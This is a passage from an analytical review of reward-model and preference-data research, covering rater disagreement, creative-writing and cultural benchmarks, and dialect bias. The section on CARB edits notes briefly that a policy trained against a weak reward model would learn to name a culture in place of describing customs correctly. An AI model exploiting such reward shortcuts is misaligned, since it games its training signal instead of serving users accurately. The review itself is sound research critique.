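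The published figures may also exaggerate the difficulty for a reward model, because they count differences in strictness as disagreement. A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 on AI limits. Jafari and colleagues take a negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist graded high, the others graded low. But a constant gap between a strict rater and a lenient one can also produce a negative alpha, even if both rank the responses identically. Comparisons remove this gap, since one person judges both responses. The remaining disagreement is about which response is better. The rule about reminders would still matter, because the strict psychiatrist would favour a response that included one, while the lenient psychiatrist might not care.

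The three psychiatrists' grades differed most for responses that could do the most harm. The average deviation was about 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. The difference is modest, and three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession. Still, a developer who hired only one of them would have got a standard of safe advice that depended on which one it chose.

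Specialists in other fields can reach a consensus. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could match experts' labels on 1,000 multiple-choice items from finance, law and biomedicine on which the experts had agreed. Four general-purpose models averaged 63% to 69% agreement with the experts. Agreement was above 80% on one legal dataset and below 50% on the other. Newer models may do better. Because the items all had an agreed answer, the results don't show whether a model could stand in for any of the three psychiatrists.

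### Trained writers and lay readers

Trained writers seem to share a standard for fiction that lay readers do not, even though fiction has no agreed answers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with the same training and 516 college-educated lay readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgements in all on writing quality and fidelity to the author's style.

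When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The lay readers had no clear preference on style but leaned towards the AI excerpts on quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the lay readers did. Their kappa was 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 among the lay readers.

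A second round of the experiment makes it less likely that the trained readers agreed simply because they all recognised and disliked AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, after which an AI detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts, down from 97%. The trained readers now preferred the AI excerpt for quality about 58% of the time, and their kappa rose to 0.67, so they agreed about which excerpts were good even when the obvious signs of AI writing had gone. Lay readers preferred the fine-tuned excerpts more often, about 70% of the time, but their kappa was still only 0.12.

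*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% after it, while 131 lay judges preferred AI writing throughout. This adds little independent support because the design is nearly the same, including the 50 authors and 28 experts. However, earlier studies also suggest that lay readers and experts differ. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which average readers rated AI writing above human writing, including work by top writers in one of them, and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers to AI.

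Trained readers were averse to text that the detector could identify as AI writing, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that aversion. Lay readers showed no such aversion, but it isn't clear whether they fail to notice clichés or notice them and don't mind. An experiment could test this by pointing out the clichés and asking lay readers to choose again. If their choices changed, training the raters would help. If not, the two groups have different tastes, and a developer who uses only trained writers is choosing their taste over that of lay readers.

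A dataset of the lay readers' choices would contain very little to learn beyond a slight preference for the models' default style, but it would be much cheaper to collect than a dataset of trained writers' choices.

### Qualities missing from the choices

Even attentive raters can only choose among the responses a developer gives them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to widen participation. The participants talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and graded 68,371 replies. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and all of them spoke English.

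The participants first rated how important various qualities were to them. Most considered factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about creativity, diversity and values. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so many people thought it essential while many others thought it hardly mattered. PRISM does not measure how far people agree about a particular reply, because only one person graded the replies to each prompt. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which left little room for a distinctive style or a careful professional answer.

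*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models offer, using a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four replies. The researchers had selected three of these to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression.

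In all five countries, preferences centred on the balanced replies, but a substantial share of people favoured each combination of values. A person's country would therefore leave much of their preference unexplained, and a reward model that gave each reply one score per country would still not match what many people there prefer.

The models varied far less than the participants. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their replies were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. The usual way to produce replies for raters is to sample several times from one model with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies sampled this way contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. More randomness in word choice did not reliably help. Replies in Hindi sometimes leaned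 further towards traditional values.

Their example is a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some readers would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the least unsatisfactory one, and no amount of such data would teach a reward model that religious readers wanted something else.

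Zhang, Milli and colleagues isolated this cause in a further experiment. They used the PRISM prompts but removed disagreement between raters by replacing the people with a language-model judge that always favoured one chosen value. The judge recognised the value reasonably well, with 86% accuracy on the contrast between traditional and secular replies and 78% on the other contrast. Policies fine-tuned on its choices among the original PRISM replies still barely changed. The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. Policies fine-tuned on choices among these replies beat their starting models about 70% to 90% of the time when the same judge compared them. The judge's errors could affect both results, but they don't explain the difference between them.

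They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset for several countries, repeats the criticism that PRISM lacks diversity of values, but cites this work as its source.

Asking a model for variety works only if it can already write the missing kind of response. Models seem able to write religious consolation. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, however, trained readers liked the models' fiction excerpts only after the models were fine-tuned on an author's books, so distinctive fiction may be beyond what models can write when simply asked. For some qualities, a developer may have to get examples from skilled people before raters have anything worth choosing.

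### Finding out which cause applies

Most preference datasets don't contain enough information to identify why raters disagree. Anthropic's public dataset and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so agreement can't be measured. Community Alignment, by contrast, has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers it covered didn't mention agreement between raters.

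A developer could run a small pilot to find out why raters disagree. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again a week later would show how much of the disagreement comes from raters changing their minds. Giving half of them more time or reference material would show whether they were missing something. If raters agree within groups but not between them, the groups probably have different standards. If specialists reject every response, the developer should replace the responses before paying for more comparisons.

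## Benchmark tests on creative writing

Trained writers agree fairly well about fiction, so a reward model could learn a pattern from their judgements. Creative writing benchmarks test whether reward models have done so, but the results conflict. General-purpose scalar reward models do little better than chance on one benchmark, while a small scalar model scores 78% on another after training on stories from the same website as the benchmark's.

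### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models succeed on benchmarks such as RewardBench mainly by detecting errors. The researchers, from ByteDance Seed and the non-profit community M-A-P, built WritingPreferenceBench to exclude errors, so that the two responses in each pair would differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

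Two creative writing instructors drafted short briefs in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to meeting minutes and product manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each brief into a full request, and the instructors revised it until both approved. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each request. An automated filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request.

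Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, graded the remaining responses after eight hours of training. A grade of 3 meant original and good enough to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, 1 meant formulaic, and 0 meant fundamentally flawed or off topic. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three raters favoured the same response, the grades differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference.

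The agreement rule excludes a pair only when some raters gave both responses the same grade, because if all three raters have a preference, at least two must prefer the same response. The one-point gap probably does more to remove close calls.

Ying and colleagues tested four scalar reward models, three generative ones and 14 language-model judges. The scalar models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best generative model reached 81.8% in English. The researchers conclude that RLHF mostly teaches models to detect objective errors, and that judging writing may require a model to reason before it chooses.

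| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

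### One strong model and several weak comparisons

The paper compares one model's score in one language, 81.8%, with an average of four models in two languages. The six generative results average about 65%, which reduces the gap between the two architectures from 29 points to 12. The generative results also differ by up to 31 points, although all three models belong to the RM-R1 family and write out their reasoning before they choose, so reasoning alone can't explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored so far above the other two. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B matched a generative model with twice as many parameters.

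The judges' results don't support the idea that reasoning helps either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not, scored 68.7% and 62.5%. Across the judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. They suggest that the judges lacked explicit training on preferences, an explanation based on training data rather than architecture.

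The scalar average also has problems. It includes AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, whose failure on poems is weak evidence about the reward models developers would use for writing. More seriously, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, as well as identical averages and standard deviations. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely by chance, so one row is very probably a copying error, and the published table doesn't show which.

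Both rows are below 50% and are included in the 52.7% average. The other six scalar results average 54.7%, so the error does not explain the scalar models' low scores. The error does weaken some of the paper's narrower claims, such as the finding that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than one with 8 billion. In English, that finding depends on a row that may belong to another model, but in Chinese the two models' scores are nearly equal.

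At least one of the scalar models did better than chance, although Ying and colleagues describe them as statistically indistinguishable from it. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, whereas a model that guessed on every pair would score between about 47% and 53% nineteen times out of twenty. The average can be near 50% even when one model has learned something useful, if others have learned the wrong thing.

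### Genres with very few pairs

The paper describes "catastrophic" failures in particular genres, and its most extreme example is AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Twenty of the 21 models' scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre almost certainly contains 11 pairs, of which AceMath-7B got two right. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 11 runs from about 2% to 52%, which just includes the 50% expected from guessing. If all 21 models had guessed, we would expect one or two of them to score at least as far from 50% as AceMath-7B did.

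Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's 81.8%, the highest scalar score in any genre, comes from nine correct choices on the same 11 poems, with an interval from 48% to 98%. Ying and colleagues report at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and the benchmark has only 600.

English scripts are a better example of a real failure. Judging from the scores, there were about 23 pairs. On these, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, with an average of about 32%, while the best two reward models scored 78% and 86%. The judges seem to share a preference that the raters did not have, but they all read the same few scripts, so their agreement doesn't show that they would do as badly on others.

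### What the filters left in

The preferred responses are longer on average than the rejected ones in the dataset's own statistics, although the abstract describes the two responses in each pair as matched for length. In English, the preferred responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long responses account for part of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458.

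A program that always picked the longer response might therefore do fairly well, but the results include no such baseline. A preference for length could explain some of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's success. The same imbalance makes the scalar models' results more surprising, because reward models often favour longer text, which should have helped them here.

Some responses may also still contain plain faults, since a pair can meet the benchmark's rules and differ in something more objective than style. The detailed grading guide allows a grade of 1 for a response that is in the wrong language or uses inappropriately technical words, and rejected English responses averaged 1.6. The criteria for non-fiction include the accuracy of facts, quotations and dates.

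The paper's claim that accuracy falls by 42 points when errors are removed is hard to accept, because it compares 95% on RewardBench with 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, and the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, raters and response length. A controlled test would put errors back into the rejected responses in WritingPreferenceBench and measure how much the same reward models improved.

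### More recent judges on the same pairs

The judges in the original test date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 263 of the pairs as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench. They showed each pair twice, reversing the order of the responses, and averaged the results.

This also shows how often a judge's choice depends on position. A judge that picks the first response in both orders has chosen a different text each time, so it is right once and wrong once and scores 50% on that pair. The last column of the table excludes those pairs and is calculated from the other two columns.

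| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs decided by position | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

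With 263 pairs, each accuracy could be off by up to about 6 points, so the order of the judges means little. General ability doesn't guarantee a good score, though, since Qwen3-32B did at least as well as the larger Qwen3-Max and better than GPT-5.2.

Low scores can have different causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by position on most pairs but agreed with the raters on 72% of the rest, which suggests that it can identify the better response when the difference is clear. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its choice when the order of the responses changed, but it agreed with the raters on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

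A written rubric did not solve either problem. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points and changed no other judge's accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Response length does not seem to be the obstacle either, because accuracy did not fall as responses got longer.

The order of the responses could also have affected the original results. Ying and colleagues describe giving a judge both responses but do not mention swapping their order. If the preferred response appeared more often in one position, a tendency to favour one position would have raised or lowered the judge's score. The same applies to a generative reward model that reads both responses at once.

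### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

The evidence that scalar models can learn to judge stories comes mostly from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which used readers' votes in place of hired raters. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and others reply with stories. Readers can vote for any story they like. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs of later ones.

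Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality, so Fein and colleagues compared stories written for the same premise, which removes most of the effect of a popular premise. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%, because small differences could easily be noise.

Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. The stories within a pair still differ in length, but always choosing the longer one would be right only half the time.

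To check the corrections, they trained small scalar models on less carefully filtered data. Without the timing rule, accuracy on the test set stopped rising at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With the timing rule but no correction for length, it reached 70% with about a million pairs, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. The full set of corrections did better with far less data. This is partly expected, because the test set follows the same rules, but it shows that a reward model will learn about timing and length if the data allow it.

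The best scalar model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The best generative model performed almost equally well. Among the untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%. An untrained Llama model of the same size as the best scalar model scored 58%.

The generative model that tied with the scalar one chose without writing out its reasoning first. When Fein and colleagues trained generative models to do so, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples, accuracy fell to 72%. This contradicts the idea that good judgements of writing need explicit reasoning, though GPT-4.1's explanations may have been poor training material. GPT-4.1 itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time.

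*EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models with human critiques, notes that the released test file repeats some comparisons, so the test set is somewhat smaller than it looks. Unless the repeats are very common, they could not explain a 5-point lead over the best judge or a 20-point gain from training.

### What a vote measures

Unlike a rater comparing two stories, a Reddit voter may have read only one of them. Reddit tends to show popular stories first, so early votes can attract more. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons. Reddit users are more often male, educated and middle-aged than the general public.

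Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what readers liked. The winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while many of the losers were dry or hard to follow. One losing science-fiction story had too many characters and kept changing its point of view. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losers. Readers therefore seem to reward some aspects of creativity, especially surprise and humour, but a quiet story with a distinctive voice might do badly.

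Another experiment tested whether the scalar reward model's preferences extend beyond Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and 46 crowdworkers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The crowdworkers chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices were no better than chance.

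This result is modest for the best and worst of 64 stories. But even a perfect reward model could not have done much better if the crowdworkers agreed with one another as little as the lay readers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study.

### StoryRMB and labels that came from models

Training on stories also helps on a third benchmark, StoryRMB, but its labels are harder to trust. In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,133 premises with four stories each. The reward model has to pick the best of the four, so guessing scores 25%.

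For 624 of the premises, all four stories came from language models. Four other models graded the stories, and for the 230 premises where their rankings disagreed strongly, students of English ranked the stories. For the other 394, the students checked a ranking based on the models' average grades, and that ranking stood if they could not decide. The remaining 509 premises had one human story and three by models. The researchers presumed the human story was best, asked the students to confirm this and dropped the uncertain cases. Only about a fifth of the labels therefore come from people ranking the stories without a suggested answer.

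Existing scalar models did badly. ArmoRM scored 49.7%, two Skywork models scored 31% and 33%, and QRM scored 14.9%. Random scoring would get about 25%, so QRM must respond to something that counts against the labelled winner. The best existing system was GPT-4o, at 66.3%. Xia and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The one based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B used as a judge without this training. The same training raised a Llama model from 24.3% to 61.4%.

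Qwen3-8B improved most where the stories differed mainly in creativity, from 53.1% to 78.8%. It gained 14 points on fluency. This suggests that creativity is learnable, though language models also produced the grades used to sort premises into these categories.

Existing reward models did much worse when the story labelled as the winner was written by a human. Xia and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards model-written text. They may be right, but the labels also rest on the assumption that readers prefer the human story. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study, trained readers did, but lay readers often did not.

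Another result suggests that the labels for stories by models largely reflect which stories other models rate highly. Xia and colleagues tried an established method of grading stories with a language model. It picked the labelled winner 94% of the time when models wrote all the candidates, but 54% of the time when the set included a human story. Human readers rarely agree closely enough about fiction for 94% to plausibly reflect their taste.

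The training data have a similar weakness, because in more than half of the 100,000 pairs a language model chose the winner or the researchers treated a larger model's story as the better one. The most convincing evidence for the new reward models therefore comes from a separate test in which people ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. The new models chose a worse story than a rival reward model did in fewer than 30% of cases.

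Reward models may also have learned a shortcut. The stories that the Qwen-based model selected had more extreme variation in sentence length than the labelled winners. Xia and colleagues suggest that it treats this feature of human prose as a sign of quality. In an earlier attempt, they used human stories directly as the winners in training, and accuracy on StoryRMB stayed below 30%. They think that model learned to recognise surface features of human writing instead of judging the story.

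### Architecture, training data or test construction

Architecture is the weakest explanation for the low scores. LitBench offers the cleanest comparison, because Fein and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same pairs. The two types tied. In WritingPreferenceBench, generative models differ more from one another than their average differs from the scalar average.

*UniCreative* (2026), which trains a writing model with a generative reward model, cites LitBench among its motivations but argues for generative comparison over Bradley-Terry scoring. Its main reason is that an isolated mark such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. This is a fair criticism of a judge that grades responses one at a time, but not of a Bradley-Terry model, which learns from comparisons too. Giving a model both responses at once also lets their order affect its choice, as LongJudgeBench shows.

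The evidence that training data matter is much stronger. On both LitBench and StoryRMB, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on stories scored about 20 points or more above models of similar size without this training, and beat much larger judges. These gains probably overstate how well such models judge writing in general, because the training and test data had much in common in each case. Training on data about writing is also not enough on its own. WQRM, a reward model trained on edits that improve prose, scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, about the same as guessing.

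Test construction explains the most dramatic claims about failure in particular genres, and perhaps some of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead. It doesn't explain the poor results of general-purpose scalar models, because the Skywork models did badly on both WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB, which use different tasks and labels. The most likely explanation is that most reward models were trained on too few comparisons decided by story quality, and that scalar models can learn from such comparisons when trained on them.

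It is still unclear how well that learning transfers, because none of these papers reports how a model trained on LitBench performs on WritingPreferenceBench. A high score would suggest that Reddit's voters and trained raters respond to many of the same qualities, while a score near 50% would mean that the model had learned only the preferences of Reddit's voters.

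## Benchmark tests on cultural judgement

Many questions about culture have answers that a researcher can look up, such as which presents people in China avoid giving. A benchmark of such questions depends less on raters' taste than a benchmark of stories does, though it covers only part of cultural sensitivity. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 test sets. Each set has a prompt and four responses, and a reward model passes if it scores the right response highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

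CARB covers ten cultures and identifies each by language. "Arabic" combines Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture, "Spanish" combines Spain and Mexico, and "English" combines the United States and Britain.

### How CARB produces right and wrong answers

The test sets cover four domains. The everyday knowledge questions (2,080 sets) come from reference material about national customs, and the values questions (2,496) come from the World Values Survey. The safety domain (2,000) uses existing collections of toxic prompts in several languages, and the language domain (2,000) covers idioms and how people use them.

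Zhang and colleagues produced each right answer by giving a strong language model the question and the matching reference material. They produced the three wrong answers by giving other models the same question with material about a different culture. For example, a model answering a question about China might see notes on American or Mexican customs on a similar topic. They then discarded any wrong answer that resembled the right one. This method probably applies mainly to everyday knowledge and values, because an appendix describes the responses in the other two domains as "natural".

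A typical wrong answer in CARB attributes one culture's customs to another, so a reward model that knows the facts can reject it. The benchmark mostly doesn't test tact and register, because few of its pairs differ only in these. A condolence letter, for example, can get every custom right and still address a widow too familiarly.

Giving each question one right answer also leaves out disagreement within a culture. This matters most for values, on which people in one country often differ widely, as the Community Alignment survey showed. A single answer can represent at most the majority or the average.

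Translation may also have removed some cultural detail. The source material for everyday knowledge and values was in English, and GPT-4o translated the questions into the other nine languages. These translations make up 3,984 of the test sets, or 46%. Three students then corrected the prompts, using web searches and translation back into a language they knew.

Students also checked the answers in a sample of 200 sets per culture, again with the help of back-translation. The main text reports agreement of over 80%, but the appendix gives 81% for the wrong answers and only 72% for the right ones. GPT-4's agreement on the right answers in the full benchmark was 65%. Some apparent reward model errors on CARB may therefore be errors in the benchmark's labels.

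### Results by language and domain

The language-model judge Qwen3-235B had the highest average score, at 76.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%, and the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. These scores understate accuracy on single comparisons, because a model must win all three comparisons in a set to pass it. If the comparisons were independent, a model would have to win each about 90% of the time to pass 73% of the sets. The same Skywork model scored 74.9% on the Chinese part of CARB but was close to chance on Chinese writing in WritingPreferenceBench, so it seems much better at recognising misplaced customs than at recognising good stories.

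All the models scored highest on safety, with most scores around 80%, and lowest on values. Rejecting a toxic reply often requires no knowledge of the culture, so the safety scores are weak evidence of cultural judgement.

Qwen3-235B beat the Skywork model in every language except English. In English, the scalar model INF-ORM-70B scored 77.5%, while the two best judges scored 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the English result to the language domain, where the responses differ only slightly, and argue that scalar models are better at fine distinctions. In one of their examples, the task is to decline a colleague's invitation politely. The response labelled as the winner ends with "love to join another time", while a losing response says "maybe I can join next time". Many native speakers would accept either, so picking the second is not clearly a cultural mistake.

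The researchers also report that reward models do better in languages with more training data. The top score in each language ranged from 70.4% for Arabic to 85.3% for German. But Thai (79.8%) and Vietnamese (78.4%) had higher top scores than English, which has the most data. The questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

Skill at judging writing doesn't seem to carry over to cultural judgement either. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model based on Qwen2.5, which appears to be the model that did best on WritingPreferenceBench, scored 54.6% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB. The general-purpose Qwen model of the same size scored 62.6% without any training as a reward model. Zhang and colleagues blame training data dominated by mathematics and code. They propose Think-as-Locals, which trains a judge to write out cultural criteria before judging.

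### Changing the custom or changing the wording

A reward model can choose the right answer for a poor reason, such as that it names the right country. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues edited 300 responses about everyday knowledge, 100 each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. One edit changed the cultural content but kept the cultural label, such as "in China". The other three kept the content but removed the label, changed the language, or rephrased the response. They measured how much each edit changed the reward model's score.

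The example below shows how the test works. Its sentences and scores are invented, and the original response would be in Chinese.

| Edit | Response | Sound model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In China, a clock is a bad present, because the phrase for giving one sounds like attending a deathbed. | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Change the content | In China, a clock is a good present, because the phrase for giving one sounds like wishing someone long life. | 0.5 | 2.7 |
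| Remove the label | A clock is a bad present, because the phrase for giving one sounds like attending a deathbed. | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Switch the language | The original sentence in Spanish | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Rephrase | People in China avoid giving clocks, since the phrase for it sounds like attending a deathbed. | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Making the content false lowers the sound model's score by 2.5 points, while the other edits lower it by at most 0.4. Making the content false lowers the weak model's score by only 0.3, but removing the label lowers it by 1.1. The weak model therefore scores a false statement about China above a true one that doesn't mention China. A policy trained to maximise its score would learn to name the culture more readily than to describe the custom correctly.

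Of the five scalar and five generative models tested, only the top scalar model and the top two generative models by CARB score behaved like the sound model. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits than to the change in content. This supports the paper's claim that weaker reward models rely on surface features, though ten models are a small sample.

The language switch is a less convincing test than the other edits. Someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, so it is reasonable for a reward model to give a Spanish answer a lower score. The test also measures only the size of the score change, so a model that raised its score when the content became false would look just as sensitive as one that lowered it.

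### Predicting the results of training

Developers want a benchmark to show which reward model will produce the best policy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-based policy separately against each of 17 reward models, using 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They tested each resulting policy on two sets of open-ended cultural questions, BLEnD and OMGEval. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference answer.

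The reward models' CARB scores predicted these grades well. A linear fit to the CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in grades (r² above 0.6) on both sets of questions, while a fit to the M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%.

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they did significantly worse outside English. Accuracy was higher with better translations and in languages with more resources. But the benchmark's items are translated from RewardBench, so they test general ability in many languages and contain little about any particular culture. They plausibly predict cultural performance less well than CARB does.

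The contrast is probably exaggerated, however. One of the 17 reward models scored 66% on CARB but only 31% on M-RewardBench, far below chance. Its row also has the same name as another row in the table, so there is probably an error. Without this model, r² for M-RewardBench rises to 0.35 on BLEnD and 0.23 on OMGEval, while the figures for CARB hardly change.

A second experiment has a similar problem. Four policies each wrote 16 responses to every question, and 20 reward models each chose the best one. The researchers compared the quality of the chosen responses with the reward models' ranks on two benchmarks, CARB and M-RewardBench. This quality can't depend on the benchmark, because the reward models, policies and questions are the same, yet the appendix gives different quality rankings for each. The table below shows the results when both comparisons use the quality rankings published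 for CARB.

| Outcome | CARB | M-RewardBench, from the published data | M-RewardBench, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, BLEnD (r²) | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Training, OMGEval (r²) | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Best of 16, average rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

CARB is still the better predictor, but the evidence does not show that a translated general benchmark is useless.

Another concern is that GPT-4o both wrote many of CARB's questions and graded the open-ended answers. The researchers report a correlation of 0.93 between its grades and those of native speakers. The best-of-16 experiment also used INCLUDE, a regional knowledge test whose fixed answers need no judge. CARB's average correlation there was 0.70, so GPT-4o's preferences can't be the whole explanation. All three outcomes reward knowledge and helpfulness, though, and none shows whether the trained policy became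 more tactful.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines whether general benchmark scores predict socially desirable preferences. It concentrates on five reward models with RewardBench scores between 83.2% and 95.0%, and looks for a correlation across a pool of 27 models. It concludes that reward models with higher benchmark scores are not always less biased.

### African American Language

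In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) converted 1,843 RewardBench items that contained no code into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models chose the reply labelled as better less often after the conversion from mainstream English to African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one case, the prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. The reward model preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested a vet when the replies were in mainstream English, but a flat refusal when they were in African American Language.

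Converting the text into dialect may account for part of the drop. Speakers gave the pronunciation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and the study does not compare these changes with equally heavy edits unrelated to dialect. Such a comparison would show whether reward models do worse on this dialect in particular or on any unusual text.

The same problem affects a second result, that all 17 models scored the original mainstream responses above the converted ones. Mire and colleagues repeated this test on 2,365 texts, mostly Twitter posts, that people had written in African American Language and others had translated into mainstream English. Nine models significantly favoured the African American Language version, six favoured the mainstream one and two had no clear preference. In both tests, the translation tended to score lower. But the posts had no prompts and were unlike the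 text that reward models usually score, so this test doesn't rule out a bias against African American Language.

The researchers also checked whether reward models favour a reply in the same variety of English as the prompt. They did for mainstream prompts, but all 17 preferred a mainstream reply when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more clearly a fault, since nobody wants a worse answer because of how they write.

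### Whose opinions score highly

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. She converted their scores for the answers into percentages and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views matched less well.

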